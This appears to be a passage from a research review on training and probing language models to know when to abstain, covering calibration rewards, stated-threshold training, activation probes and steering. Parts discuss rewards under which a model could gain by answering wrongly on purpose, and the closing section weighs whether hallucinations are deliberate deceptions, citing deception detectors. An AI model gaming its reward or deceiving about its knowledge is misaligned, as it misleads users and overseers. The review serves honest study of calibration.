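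The model got only 32% of the hard BigMath problems right, so it should have abandoned them under either risky reward. But its accuracy on them fell by just five points with the log loss and hardly fell with the doubled Brier loss. Perhaps a model that gains reward by answering most of its training questions never learns to treat the hard ones differently. Tan and colleagues leave open exactly when this behaviour appears.

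When the model gave up, it sometimes wrote "Unknown" and stated a confidence of 0. This looks just like an honest admission of ignorance, and in a sense it is one. A reward that favours writing "Unknown" when confidence is below 65% sets the same threshold as a rule that penalises errors and lets the model abstain. But the developer hadn't chosen that threshold and wanted the model's best answer with an honest confidence in it.

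Tan and colleagues also connect RLCR to the open rubrics that Kalai and colleagues proposed. Adding up open-rubric points over every threshold can give the RLCR reward, just as adding up penalties over every threshold gives the Brier score. If the points at each threshold *t* are weighted by 2(1 − t), a model that states a confidence *q* earns 1 − (1 − q)² for a right answer and loses q² for a wrong one. A more reliable answer never has a lower expected score at any threshold, so its expected total can't be lower either. Any other nonnegative weights also give a reward under which a model can't gain by making deliberate errors, as long as the totals are finite.

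A developer who prefers the log loss can scale it down. Tan and colleagues multiplied it by about 0.19, which makes a 1-point bonus large enough for any confidence above 1 in 203. Accuracy then stayed close to that of the model rewarded only for correctness, and it rose slightly on DeepMath.

Rewards that are safe in theory also differ in how they treat small mistakes. Some penalise slight overconfidence less than slight underconfidence, and others do the opposite. The trained models mostly leaned in the direction with the smaller penalty. One of the rewards that favour caution gives *q* points for a right answer and *q* + ln(1 − *q*) for a wrong one. On DeepMath, models trained with it reached accuracies between 23% and 33%, compared with 39% to 53% for the reward for correctness alone. A reward that gives no incentive to answer wrongly can therefore still train a worse model. Part of the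 reason may be that this reward increases very little when a poor answer improves, about half as much as RLCR.

### Training the decision to abstain

Other experiments reward the model directly for choosing well between answering and abstaining. Damani and colleagues trained one model with 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for abstaining. When they later told it never to abstain, it was as accurate as the RLCR model, but its calibration error was 0.31. A reward like this teaches a model only whether its chance of being right is above or below 50%. Damani and colleagues warn that a model that has learned to abstain on hard questions may stop attempting them, and so never learn to solve them.

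In October 2026, Terven and colleagues tested whether Qwen3-14B could learn to abstain at a threshold stated in the prompt. They trained it at thresholds of 60%, 75% and 90% and tested it at 65% and 85%, using their scale on which abstaining earns 0. They compared four training recipes and ran each three times from different random starting points.

They also left the model unchanged and trained a separate selector to decide which of its answers to release. The selector was a copy of the model trained on 8,000 of the original's answers, each marked right or wrong. A simpler filter used the original model's P(True), adjusted on questions with known answers. The table averages results over the two test thresholds. NQ-Open is a second set of factual questions not used in training.

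| Method | TriviaQA: answered | Wrong among answered | TriviaQA score | NQ-Open score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model, told the threshold | 79.4% | 42.9% | −0.141 | −0.279 |
| Best of the four training recipes | 27.6% | 22.1% | +0.009 | −0.023 |
| P(True) filter | 20.2% | 23.0% | +0.024 | −0.031 |
| Trained selector | 30.9% | 14.5% | +0.042 | −0.012 |
| Always abstaining | 0% | – | 0 | 0 |

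Reinforcement learning clearly made the model more cautious, but the trained model scored about the same as a program that never answers. The differences between recipes were inconclusive because each one changed direction between runs. Raising the stated threshold from 65% to 85% reduced the share of questions the model answered by only about 2 percentage points. The reduction was the same size when the training reward had ignored the stated threshold and always used 75%.

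Terven and colleagues identify one possible obstacle. Their training method samples eight replies to a question and reinforces those that score higher than the others. If all eight are answers, a right one scores 1 − *t* and a wrong one −*t*, so the difference is 1 point whatever the threshold. The threshold affects what the model learns only when the eight replies include both answers and abstentions, which seldom happens if the model rarely abstains at the start.

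The selector gave the clearest improvement on TriviaQA. It released 50% more answers than the P(True) filter, and a smaller share of them were wrong. Its AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for P(True). Adjusting P(True) on the selector's training data didn't produce the same gain, so the selector must have learned to rank answers better, not just where to set the cut-off.

The selector's AUROC also rose on NQ-Open, from 0.65 to 0.79, but the selector still scored below zero. Part of the shortfall comes from strict grading, which accepts only answers that match a listed wording. In a check of 150 replies, 40 that had been marked wrong were right. Correcting the labels in that sample raised the selector's score to −0.004, still no better than always abstaining.

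### Training on stated thresholds

Moon had found that prompts stating a threshold barely affected small open models. In the November 2026 study, Moon fine-tuned one of these models, OLMo 3 7B, on 2,276 trivia questions to teach it the rule. When the prompt stated a threshold of 50% or 90%, Moon trained the model to answer only if its adjusted P(True) exceeded that threshold. When the prompt stated no rule or told the model never to abstain, Moon trained it to always answer. Moon then tested the model at these thresholds and at others not used in training.

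A second, later version was trained at four thresholds instead of two, with 50% more examples. The table shows the share of questions each version answered.

| Stated threshold | Trained at 50% and 90% | Trained at 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 17% | 64% |
| 50% | 31% | 27% |
| 75% | 1% | 5% |

The model trained at two thresholds answered fewer questions at 30% than at 50%, the reverse of what the rule requires. At 75% it did no better than if it had always abstained. The training targets may partly explain these results. At 90%, only 3.3% of the training questions had an answer as the target, which in effect teaches the model that a high number means "abstain".

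The learned caution also depended on the prompt's wording. When Moon added "Keep your reply to a few words" before the question, the share of questions answered at a 75% threshold rose from 1% to more than 93%. When the prompt stated the rule as a penalty for errors, equivalent to thresholds between 50% and 80%, the model answered 32% to 42% of questions, and larger penalties did not reduce that share.

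Moon also tested whether the model had learned anything about itself. As a control, the study trained OLMo 3 on targets taken from another model's P(True). If the original training had taught OLMo 3 to use its own knowledge, the model should have been better than the control at choosing which questions to answer. It wasn't, so Moon concludes that the model had learned which questions are generally difficult.

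Training at four thresholds fixed part of the problem. The model answered fewer questions as the threshold rose, and it beat constant abstention at 40% and 60%, two thresholds not used in training. But it gained nothing at 75%, and asking for a short reply again made it answer 93% of the questions. Moon trained this version only once, so some of the difference could be luck.

Teaching OLMo 3 to state its adjusted P(True) as a number went worse. In two of three runs, the model ended up stating 29% for nearly every answer. Its Brier score improved a lot because 29% was much closer to its real accuracy than the near-certainty it had stated before, but giving nearly every answer the same confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

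Applying the threshold outside the model, to the adjusted P(True), worked better than either kind of training. It beat always abstaining at every threshold tested from 30% to 75%, but not at 90%. At 75%, it did so when the adjustment used 200 questions with known answers, but not when it used 100.

The recipe that failed with OLMo 3 had better results when Moon used it on Qwen2.5-7B. At the 90% threshold, 29% of that model's training questions had an answer as the target. When it was tested at a 75% threshold, which it hadn't seen in training, its score rose from −0.054 to +0.088, with 1 point for a right answer and a loss of 3 for a wrong one. It also chose better when to answer if it was trained on its own P(True) rather than another model's, as it should if it had learned something about its own knowledge. This was a single run tested on 500 questions. Moon also cites 2025 experiments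 by Mohamadi and colleagues, in which a model trained to handle many penalties responded only weakly to the one in the prompt. Separate models, each trained for one penalty, did better than an external threshold when the penalty for errors was high.

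## Reading ignorance from a model's activations

Most of the methods described so far depend on what a model writes. A probe instead predicts from the model's activations whether it will be right, so the model doesn't have to state a number or follow a rule. Researchers need access to the activations, so they mostly study open models.

### From activations to a probability

The first step is to find out which questions the model answers correctly. In *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models*, Kazei puts 784 questions to Qwen3-1.7B and has the same model grade each reply. It marks 235 replies as correct, 402 as wrong and 147 as refusals.

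The researcher then records the activations for each question, usually at the last token of the prompt, and picks a layer. Trying every layer and reporting the best result makes a probe look slightly better than it is. Kazei tries 29 layers and warns that this alone can produce an advantage of a point or two.

The next step is to find weights that separate the two groups. The simplest way is to take the difference of means:

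*v* = (average *h* when the model is right) − (average *h* when it is wrong)

The score for a new question is then *v · h*. The usual alternative is logistic regression, which adjusts the weights to predict the labels as well as possible and accounts for how much each activation varies.

Suppose there are only two activations. On average, the first is 2 higher when the model is right than when it is wrong, and the second is 1 higher. Among right answers and among wrong ones, the activations are independent and normally distributed, with standard deviations of 4 and 0.5. The difference of means weights them 2 to 1, so the noisier first activation dominates and the AUROC is about 0.67. The best weights divide each difference by the variance, giving 2/16 and 1/0.25, or 1 to 32, and raise the AUROC to about 0.93. When Kazei separated refusals from wrong answers in Qwen3-1.7B, the directions from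 these two methods were 63° apart. Logistic regression should do better with plenty of data, but it can also more easily fit chance patterns in the sample.

The researcher must then test the weights on new questions, which is easy to get wrong. Kirin (2026), in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models*, reports that an earlier paper on the same model built several examples from each item and split them at random between the training and test sets. Examples from the same item ended up in both sets, which inflated the results.

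The score is not yet a probability. A common conversion, called Platt scaling, is

probability = 1/(1 + e^−(αs + β)),

where *s* is the score, and the researcher chooses α and β to minimise the log score on further questions with known labels. With α = 2 and β = −1, a score of 0.5 becomes 50% and a score of 1.5 becomes 88%. As long as α is positive, the order of the questions and the AUROC stay the same.

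A Brier score can then grade the result. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used such probes to predict whether a passage contained the answer to a question. For Qwen2.5-7B, the Brier score was 0.088 on new articles, compared with 0.25 for always predicting 50%. *What Am I Missing?* (2026) reports scores for predicting whether a model will be right, from 0.157 for Qwen3-1.7B to 0.121 for Qwen3-14B. Part of that improvement may only reflect the larger model's higher accuracy, which can lower a Brier score by itself.

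### Before the answer or after it

At the last token of the prompt, the activations are the same whatever reply the model goes on to write. A probe on them can therefore estimate how likely the model is to get the question right, as P(IK) does, but can't separate right replies from wrong ones. If six of ten sampled replies are right, the best estimate it can give is 60%. A probe applied after the answer can also estimate whether that particular answer is right, but a program that has to decide whether to search before the model writes anything can use only the earlier probe.

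Activations read before the model answers can be quite informative. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) uses them to predict whether a model's first attempt at a program will pass its tests, with an AUROC of 0.881, compared with 0.657 for a prediction from prompt length. *No Answer Needed* finds that such activations predict correctness better than stated confidence does, but its probes carry over poorly to mathematical reasoning, perhaps because success in mathematics depends on steps the model hasn't yet taken.

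When a model reasons at length, it may state its answer before the final line. Kirin studied Ouro-RLTT, a model with 2.6 billion parameters that runs the same 48 layers four times for each token. In earlier versions of the study, the probe used activations from just before the final-answer line. But in one set of logic problems, 56% of the replies had already stated the correct conclusion by then, so the probe could have been checking an existing answer instead of forecasting one. Kirin posted the study in July 2026 and rewrote it in November with a stricter test, which used only the first 48 tokens of replies that had not yet stated an answer. In that test, the probe's AUROC was 0.758, compared with 0.515 for a prediction from the probabilities of the tokens written so far.

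### Directions for unanswerable questions

Lavi, Milo and Geva (2025), in *Detecting (Un)answerability in Large Language Models with Linear Directions*, looked for a direction that marks questions a given passage cannot answer. In one example, the passage places Norman architecture before Early Gothic, and the question is what came after Early Gothic. The labels come from the dataset, not the model's replies. The direction therefore concerns information missing from the prompt rather than a gap in what the model has learned.

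For each of four datasets, Lavi and colleagues calculated the difference of means at every layer and at several tokens after the question, using 1,200 examples, half of them unanswerable. They kept the direction that most increased the chance of the reply "unanswerable" when added to the activations.

On new questions from the same dataset, this direction did slightly worse than logistic regression, with an average F1 of 83.7% versus 86.5% in Llama 3 8B and 82.4% versus 87.8% in Gemma 3 12B. On the other datasets it usually did better. The share of unanswerable questions it caught fell by 7.4% on average, compared with 30.2% for logistic regression. However, logistic regression transferred better to MuSiQue, where answering means combining facts from several paragraphs.

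Much of the direction's remaining drop in performance on new datasets came from the cut-off. Its scores still separated the two kinds of question, but the best cut-off differed between datasets. Choosing a new one with labelled examples from the new dataset brought the results to within 2.6%, on average, of those from directions calculated on that dataset. Lavi and colleagues did not adjust the cut-off for logistic regression, so some of its larger drop may also come from the cut-off.

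The directions also worked fairly well on SelfAware, a dataset that includes philosophical and subjective questions, with an F1 of 71% to 79% using an adjusted cut-off. On questions with false premises, the F1 was only 59% to 62%. Lavi and colleagues checked 100 mistakes by hand and found that 26 came from wrong labels in the datasets.

### Transfer to other kinds of question

Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues ran a broader test with six models and six datasets in *Knowing When Not to Answer* (October 2026). They fitted a logistic-regression probe on one dataset and applied it unchanged to another. The table shows how well probes carried over between datasets whose questions are unanswerable for the same reason.

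| Why the question has no answer | Datasets | AUROC on the other dataset |
|---|---|---|
| A maths problem leaves out information | SUM, UMWP | 0.77–0.97 |
| The passage leaves out the answer | SQuAD 2.0, MuSiQue | 0.77–0.90 |
| Nobody knows, or people disagree | SelfAware, KUQ | 0.66–0.81, after removing word cues |

The mathematics result is convincing because SUM pairs each solvable problem with a nearly identical one that lacks something needed to solve it. A classifier that used only the words in the problem did worse than chance on SUM.

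Probes for questions that nobody can answer, often called known unknowns, carried over poorly to mathematics. A probe fitted on SelfAware had an AUROC of about 0.995 on new SelfAware questions but only 0.46 to 0.57 on SUM. One possible explanation is that models represent "nobody knows" and "the problem leaves something out" differently.

The wording of the questions offers a simpler explanation. SelfAware's unanswerable questions include "Did we invent math or discover it?", while its answerable ones are factual questions from another source. The same kind of word-based classifier tells them apart with an AUROC of 0.94. A probe could therefore do very well on SelfAware by recognising philosophical questions, but this would not help it with a maths problem. To test this explanation, Kamiński and colleagues removed the part of the activations that they could predict from the words and refitted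 the SelfAware probe.

| Model | AUROC on SUM, original activations | AUROC on SUM, word cues removed |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.47 | 0.61 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 0.55 | 0.77 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 0.51 | 0.80 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.52 | 0.79 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 0.57 | 0.63 |
| Granite 4.1 8B | 0.46 | 0.53 |

Much of the apparent separation disappeared in three models. Probes fitted on KUQ, the other set of known unknowns, had an AUROC above 0.65 on SUM in one model at one choice of layer, but in three models at another. Kamiński and colleagues call the question unresolved and say that resolving it would require known unknowns worded like the answerable questions.

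Even a probe that ranks questions well on new material can be hard to use for deciding when to abstain. Kamiński and colleagues built a program that abstained whenever a probe fitted on other kinds of question gave at least a 50% chance that a question was unanswerable. In the two models they examined most closely, it abstained on 94% to 99% of the maths problems and on none of the SQuAD questions. Across four models, the program responded correctly 52% to 61% of the time, compared with 32% to 43% for the unaided models and 58% to 66% for the models given a one-line prompt telling them to abstain.

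How well a probe for correctness transfers between sets of questions seems to depend on the model. Kazei moved probes between three sets of factual questions and measured their advantage over always guessing the more common label. The probes kept 81% of this advantage in Llama 3.2 3B, but transfer failed in Qwen3-1.7B and Gemma 2 2B. Kazei notes that Llama 3's training included a stage that taught it to refuse questions it had confidently got wrong, and that the reports on the other two models describe nothing similar. That could explain the difference, but three models are too few to show it.

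### Topic, popularity and the choice of examples

Features of a question other than its wording can also mislead researchers about what a probe has learned. *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts* (2025) points out that if a model makes more mistakes about history than about other subjects, a probe can predict errors by recognising history questions. The probe can also learn that the model usually gets yes-or-no questions right. Someone could make both predictions without looking inside the model.

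Dates are another clue. Models know little about events after their training ended, so if a test mixes easy older questions with recent ones, a probe can do well by noticing "2025" in the question. Kazei's benchmark, ConfabQA, therefore includes obscure older facts, such as who won the Academy Award for Best Actor at the 1968 ceremony. (It was Rod Steiger, but Qwen3-1.7B confidently named someone else.)

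Kazei also compared each probe with classifiers that used only features of the question, such as its words, length, subject and expected difficulty. For predicting whether Qwen3-1.7B would be right, activations improved accuracy by 2.4 percentage points over the best of these classifiers. On the obscure questions alone, the probe did 2.5 points worse than the best classifier. Both differences could be due to chance. But on two other sets of factual questions, the probe for Llama 3.2 3B beat the question-only classifiers by 21 to 25 points, so some models' activations contain much more information about whether the model will be right than the question does.

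It was easier to predict whether Qwen3-1.7B would refuse or give a wrong answer. Activations added 7.4 points on this task, and 16.3 points for Gemma 2 2B. But predicting a refusal is not the same as detecting ignorance, because all of Qwen3-1.7B's refusals were on questions about events after its training data ended, and it answered hundreds of other questions wrongly without refusing.

Popularity is harder to classify as a confound. Models know more about famous subjects because their training text mentions them more often. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026) uses this to test whether a score calculated from activations measures familiarity. If it does, the score should rise steadily with a subject's popularity, and made-up names should score lowest. Such a score would help predict errors, but a model can be familiar with a subject without knowing every fact about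 it. For example, it might have read a lot about *To Serve and Protect* without learning which station first showed it. A researcher could separate familiarity from knowledge by comparing easy and hard questions about the same subject.

The examples used to fit a probe can also make its task too easy. Zhang and colleagues fitted two probes to detect questions that a passage could not answer. They fitted the first on unanswerable questions paired with related passages, such as a question about the Western Bloc with a passage about the Eastern Bloc. They fitted the second on the same questions with the passage deleted, so it could succeed just by detecting whether there was a passage. They tested both on unanswerable questions with passages.

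| Model | Fitted with passages: Brier / AUROC | Fitted without: Brier / AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.088 / 0.947 | 0.106 / 0.923 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.099 / 0.934 | 0.121 / 0.904 |

Zhang and colleagues converted both probes' scores to probabilities using the same labelled questions, all of which had passages. The gap remained because the probe fitted without passages ranked the questions less accurately, and this kind of conversion cannot correct a ranking. But when they combined the difference of means in Gemma with a score from the model's output, the version fitted without passages did slightly better.

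A high AUROC can mean little. On their second dataset, RepLiQA, the Qwen probe had an AUROC of 0.996, but a classifier that read only the question, without the passage or any activations, reached 0.982. Servedio, De Bellis and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are the Hidden States Hiding Something?* that probes for separating true statements from false ones are often trained on unrealistic synthetic statements, which limits how well the results apply elsewhere.

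### What activations add to cheaper signals

Question difficulty could still have explained the AUROC of 0.758 in Kirin's stricter test. Kirin therefore ran another test on 1,164 new logic problems and added six facts about each problem to the comparison, including its length and the number of steps in its proof.

| What the prediction uses | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Token probabilities | 0.530 |
| Token probabilities and question features | 0.681 |
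| Activations | 0.683 |
| All of these | 0.734 |

Activations appear to add 0.153 over token probabilities alone. Activations add only 0.053 when the comparison also includes the question features, with a 95% interval from −0.006 to 0.109, so the test doesn't clearly show a gain.

Comparing two replies to the same question controls for the question's difficulty. The probe scored the right reply higher than the wrong one in 74% of 73 pairs, so it had learned something besides difficulty. But a classifier that used only the words of the prompt and the first 48 tokens of the reply did as well, at 75%. In a larger set of 237 pairs, the probe was right 76% of the time when the wrong reply reached its answer first, and 52% of the time otherwise. It may therefore have learned to detect replies that reach an answer quickly. On grade-school maths problems and in another version of Ouro, the probe's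 results on such pairs were not clearly better than chance.

*Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (Li, Ma and Wang, October 2026) measured how much activations add to the other evidence available once the model has replied. Li, Ma and Wang built a strong baseline from the prompt, the text of the reply, token probabilities, the model's agreement with itself over repeated samples and, in one task, its stated confidence. They then added the score from a probe on the activations and checked how much AUROC improved.

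In one task, the models had to give the codes that cybersecurity catalogues use for attack techniques and software weaknesses. A reply counted as wrong if it contained a code that didn't exist. The other task was a multiple-choice test on cybersecurity.

| Task and model | Without activations | Activations alone | Together | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codes, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9889 | 0.9438 | 0.9905 | 0.0016 |
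| Codes, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9712 | 0.9148 | 0.9752 | 0.0040 |
| Multiple choice, Qwen2.5-7B | 0.8198 | 0.8292 | 0.8487 | 0.0289 |
| Multiple choice, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7465 | 0.7916 | 0.8061 | 0.0596 |

The probe's AUROC was higher on the codes task, but the probe added less there because the other signals were already nearly perfect. For Qwen, the code alone gave an AUROC of 0.98, perhaps partly because the same invented codes could appear in both the training and test data. The gains look more similar when measured as shares of the remaining gap to a perfect score. Activations closed about 14% of that gap for both models on the codes task, and 16% for Qwen and 24% for Llama on multiple choice.

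The gain depends on how thorough the comparison is. Llama usually explained its multiple-choice answers, and when Li, Ma and Wang included the full explanation along with the chosen option, the gain fell from 0.0596 to 0.0387. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, similarly found that controlling for the confidence visible in the output removed an average of 60.3% of the signal from activation probes across 14 models.

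This overlap matters less if the other signals take a lot of compute to obtain. Measuring a model's agreement with itself means generating several replies, while a probe needs only activations that the model has already computed for one reply. A probe may therefore help a developer who lacks the compute for repeated sampling. Kirin found that using the probe to decide when to abstain raised accuracy on the remaining answers by 4.2 points when the model answered 70% of the questions. Once several answers to the same question were available, though, adding the early probe to their agreement gave no measurable improvement.

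### Choosing answers by direction

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, argue that a model's activations contain more information about which answer is right than its output does. This claim depends heavily on how they compared the two. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average activations for the wrong answers from the activations for the right one, then averaged these differences to get a single direction. To answer a new multiple-choice question, they ran the model on each option and chose the one whose activations lay furthest along that direction.

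They compared this method with choosing the option the model rated most probable. The direction raised Gemma 2 2B's accuracy on a set of science questions from 44.4% to 66.5%. Across five models, it gained up to 32 points on tests of science and general knowledge, and 38 to 52 points on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Its AUROC for separating right answers from wrong ones was 0.693, compared with 0.578 for the probability.

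That was a weak comparison. The direction was learned from 50 labelled questions, while the probability method used none. An answer's total probability also depends on its length and how common its wording is, so it can be a poor guide to which option the model favours.

The gains of up to 32 points therefore don't show that the activations contained information missing from the output. A fairer test would train both methods on the same labelled questions, as Li, Ma and Wang did when they fitted classifiers to the output signals.

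Armstrong and colleagues also argue that models represent correctness separately for different tasks. They base this on two small models, in which the directions for different tests were nearly at right angles. But a direction calculated from the science questions also improved accuracy on related general-knowledge questions. Two directions can evidently be nearly at right angles and still rank many answers the same way, so a large angle between them is weak evidence that they measure different things.

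The gains were largest on TruthfulQA, where choosing the most probable option was right on 29% to 40% of the questions and using the direction was right on 72% to 81%. The questions tend to elicit false answers that people often repeat, so a model could give such an answer a high probability even if its activations distinguish it from the truth. But the true answers may share a cautious style, and a direction learned from 50 examples could reflect that style instead of truth.

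## Whether the internal signal drives the answer

A successful probe shows that information is present in a model's activations, but not that the model uses it. To test this, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's answer changes.

The usual method, called steering, adds a direction *v* to the activations while the model is running:

new *h* = *h* + α*v*

The number α sets the strength and sign of the push. If the model's abstentions depend on *v*, pushing one way should increase them and pushing the other way should reduce them. Researchers can also remove a direction from the model and check whether the behaviour disappears, which is better evidence that the model normally relies on that direction. A very hard push in any direction can disrupt a model, so careful studies also try pushes of the same size in random directions.

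### Recognising a name

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, looked for directions using a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. Researchers call these directions features, and many respond to something a person can name.

The team asked two Gemma 2 models, with 2 and 9 billion parameters, about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They called a subject known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and unknown if it got every fact wrong. In the smaller model, one feature responded to known names such as "Michael Jordan" and *12 Angry Men*, and another to unknown ones such as "Michael Joordan" and *20 Angry Men*.

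They then steered the chat version of the smaller model on 100 questions about unknown subjects, some of which it already declined to answer. Adding the unknown-name feature raised refusals to almost 100% for all four kinds of subject. Adding the known-name feature lowered them slightly, and in one example it made the model invent facts about Wilson Brown, a player who does not exist. Removing the unknown-name direction from the model's weights made refusals much rarer, so the model seems to rely on it. But the added features were scaled to about twice the size of the activations, and the effects were weaker in Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B.

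The unknown-name feature also interferes with recall. For the model to answer a question about Jordan, components called attention heads must copy facts from the position of the name to the end of the prompt. Adding the feature made these heads attend less to the name, even when the model knew the subject.

When asked whether it was sure it knew a subject, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown subjects, and steering changed this only modestly. The same signal can evidently have a large effect on whether a model declines to answer but only a small one on what it reports about its own knowledge.

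In 2025 Anthropic found a similar mechanism in its model Claude 3.5 Haiku. Its researchers were surprised to find that the model declines by default. A group of "can't answer" features is active whenever a user asks something, and unfamiliar names strengthen them. When the model recognises a name, other features suppress this group and the model answers. Claude therefore said that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but apologised when asked which sport Michael Batkin plays.

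The researchers tested this by switching features on and off. Activating the "known answer" features during the Batkin question made Claude name an apparently random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them during the Jordan question sometimes made Claude output words such as "Underspecified" instead of an answer.

The pathway fails when Claude recognizes a name but does not know the fact requested. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude named a famous one on image recognition that Karpathy did not write. Some of the "known answer" features were active, though more weakly than for Jordan, and strongly suppressing them made Claude decline. When asked about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, Claude declined without this intervention.

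These case studies each examine a single prompt in one model, so they show that the pathway exists but not how many of Claude's errors it explains. The researchers needed large interventions to get interesting effects, and activating the unfamiliar-name features was not enough to make Claude decline the Jordan question. They concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

### Raising and lowering confidence

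Kumaran and colleagues studied models' confidence in a particular answer, which is different from recognising a subject. They measured each model's confidence in its multiple-choice answers before offering it the option to abstain. In GPT-4o, this confidence predicted abstention about ten times as strongly as the question's difficulty did. GPT-4o abstained about half the time when its confidence was 77%. Confidence also predicted abstention in Gemma 3 27B, DeepSeek and Qwen. The researchers left out Llama 3.1 70B because it abstained on only 4% of questions.

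They steered only Gemma. To get the steering direction, they averaged its activations on 25 questions where it strongly favored an answer over abstaining, then subtracted the average on 25 questions where it favored one only slightly. Gemma had answered all 50 correctly, so the difference could not simply reflect whether its answers were right or wrong.

Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of 500 new questions. The strongest push towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and the strongest push towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. These pushes were at most 6% of the size of the activations, far weaker than those in the work on names.

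Accuracy on the questions Gemma answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7% between the two extremes, so about half of the extra answers were correct, twice the rate of random guessing among four options. The push towards low confidence had therefore made Gemma withhold many correct answers.

It is less clear what exactly the researchers changed. They chose the 50 questions by subtracting Gemma's probability of abstaining from its probability for its best answer, so the direction may partly represent "choose the abstain option". They estimate that 67% of the effect came from confidence moving between abstaining and the real answers, and 26% from a change in how Gemma acts on a given level of confidence. But Gemma picks whichever option has the highest probability, so the 67% figure comes close to restating that Gemma's choices changed. The experiment shows that a small internal change controls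 whether Gemma answers, but not that this decision depends on a separate estimate of its chance of being right.

Gemma's activations also did not seem to hold better information about correctness than its output probabilities. A probe on the activations just before the answer separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.59, compared with 0.62 for the probabilities. Gemma abstains when its confidence is low, whether or not its answer would have been right. Once the researchers had accounted for the confidence in its probabilities and the confidence it stated, any remaining information about correctness predicted abstention no better than chance (0.51).

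### Deciding to refuse and being right

Kazei's *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* gives a reason to expect refusal to be easier to find in a model's activations than correctness. The model decides whether to refuse, so something in its activations must encode that decision. But whether an answer is correct also depends on the world, and the model may have no representation of that.

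The probe results for Qwen3-1.7B fit this argument. Its activations predicted refusals clearly better than features of the question did, but improved predictions of correctness by at most 3 points. Llama 3.2 3B is an exception, with a much stronger correctness signal.

The refusal probe mostly detected the word that Qwen was about to write. Kazei worked out which words the probe's direction makes more likely, and the top ten were all versions of "as". Qwen's refusals nearly always begin "As of my knowledge cutoff".

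Kazei then pushed the activations once, at the last token of the prompt, and left them alone while Qwen generated its answer. Each row below covers 30 questions. The push away from refusing was 1.2 times the typical size of the activations, and the push towards refusing was 0.9 times.

| Qwen's original reply | Pushed away from refusing | Pushed towards refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer | 10% refused | 97% opened like a refusal, 30% refused |
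| Refusal | 77% gave a wrong answer, 17% refused | All refused |
| Right answer | 93% still right | 63% opened like a refusal, 57% still right |

The push affected how Qwen's response began far more than whether Qwen refused to answer. Qwen could begin "As of 2024" and still give an answer. Forcing it to start with those words, without changing its activations, also produced real refusals about a third of the time. When Kazei pushed along the correctness direction instead, the push had no comparable effect and there was no sign of added knowledge.

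Qwen also seems to have the opposite default from Claude. It attempts an answer unless something, apparently a date after its training ended, triggers a refusal. Kazei searched 32,768 features for one that marked wrong answers, as another marked refusals, but found only features for topics and phrasing. The search could have missed a signal because it used one autoencoder, which captured about half of the variation in the activations.

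Steering also worked in Gemma 2 2B, where pushes smaller than the activations turned 30% to 40% of wrong answers into refusals, compared with 3% to 20% for random directions. Llama 3.2 3B gave too few wrong answers on this benchmark for a proper test, because it refused nearly every question about recent events that it couldn't answer. All of these models are small, and Kazei had not systematically checked the benchmark's answers. An automated review of the benchmark's 400 unverified questions flagged 22 as having a wrong answer or a false premise, and 43 as ambiguous.

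### Does a model know that it is guessing?

Scott Alexander argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations* (2026) that the internal signal does drive the answer. He compares a model to a student who has no idea who invented the cotton gin but might write "Thomas Edison" on the off chance of a point. In his view, the model also gives its best guess while knowing that the guess is probably wrong. Alexander first meant to call such answers lies, but friends objected that the model has no better answer to hide.

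The comparison with exams fits grading by accuracy better than it fits pretraining. The log score used in pretraining penalises misplaced probability, contrary to Alexander's claim that training does not punish wrong guesses. A reader of the blog made the same objection.

Alexander's main evidence is that features related to deception become active while a model is hallucinating. Such features may also respond to other things, which weakens this evidence. The lie detector in *Representation Engineering* (2023) also reacted when a model merely discussed the consequences of lying. *Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) criticizes earlier tests of deception for often failing to distinguish it from ignorance, so a detector could pass them by detecting ignorance. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) points out that even a feature that is reliably active during deception could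 be a by-product of it.

A mismatch between a probe's result and a model's answer does not prove dishonesty either. Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) found that probes were often more accurate than the model's own output just because they were better calibrated on uncertain answers. Another reader of Astral Codex Ten compared this to human memory. Brain activity can differ between true and false memories even when people are equally sure of both, so an internal difference does not show that anyone is aware of it.

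The other reading is that the model detects whether a subject is familiar but has no separate signal for whether it knows the fact. The Karpathy example supports this. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) tested the idea in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, using 12,293 facts with Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. They blocked attention to the subject's name and measured how much the model's prediction changed. They classed a wrong answer as "associated" if the prediction changed more than it did for the average correct answer. They took this to mean that the model had drawn on what it had learned about the subject, as when it says that Barack Obama was born in Chicago. They classed other wrong answers, such as a guess at the birthplace of the obscure Brenda Johnston, as "unassociated".

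| Llama 3 8B | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Number of errors | 1,406 | 7,381 |
| AUROC for telling them from right answers | 0.48–0.69 | 0.86–0.93 |
| Refused after training to refuse them | 33% | 82% |

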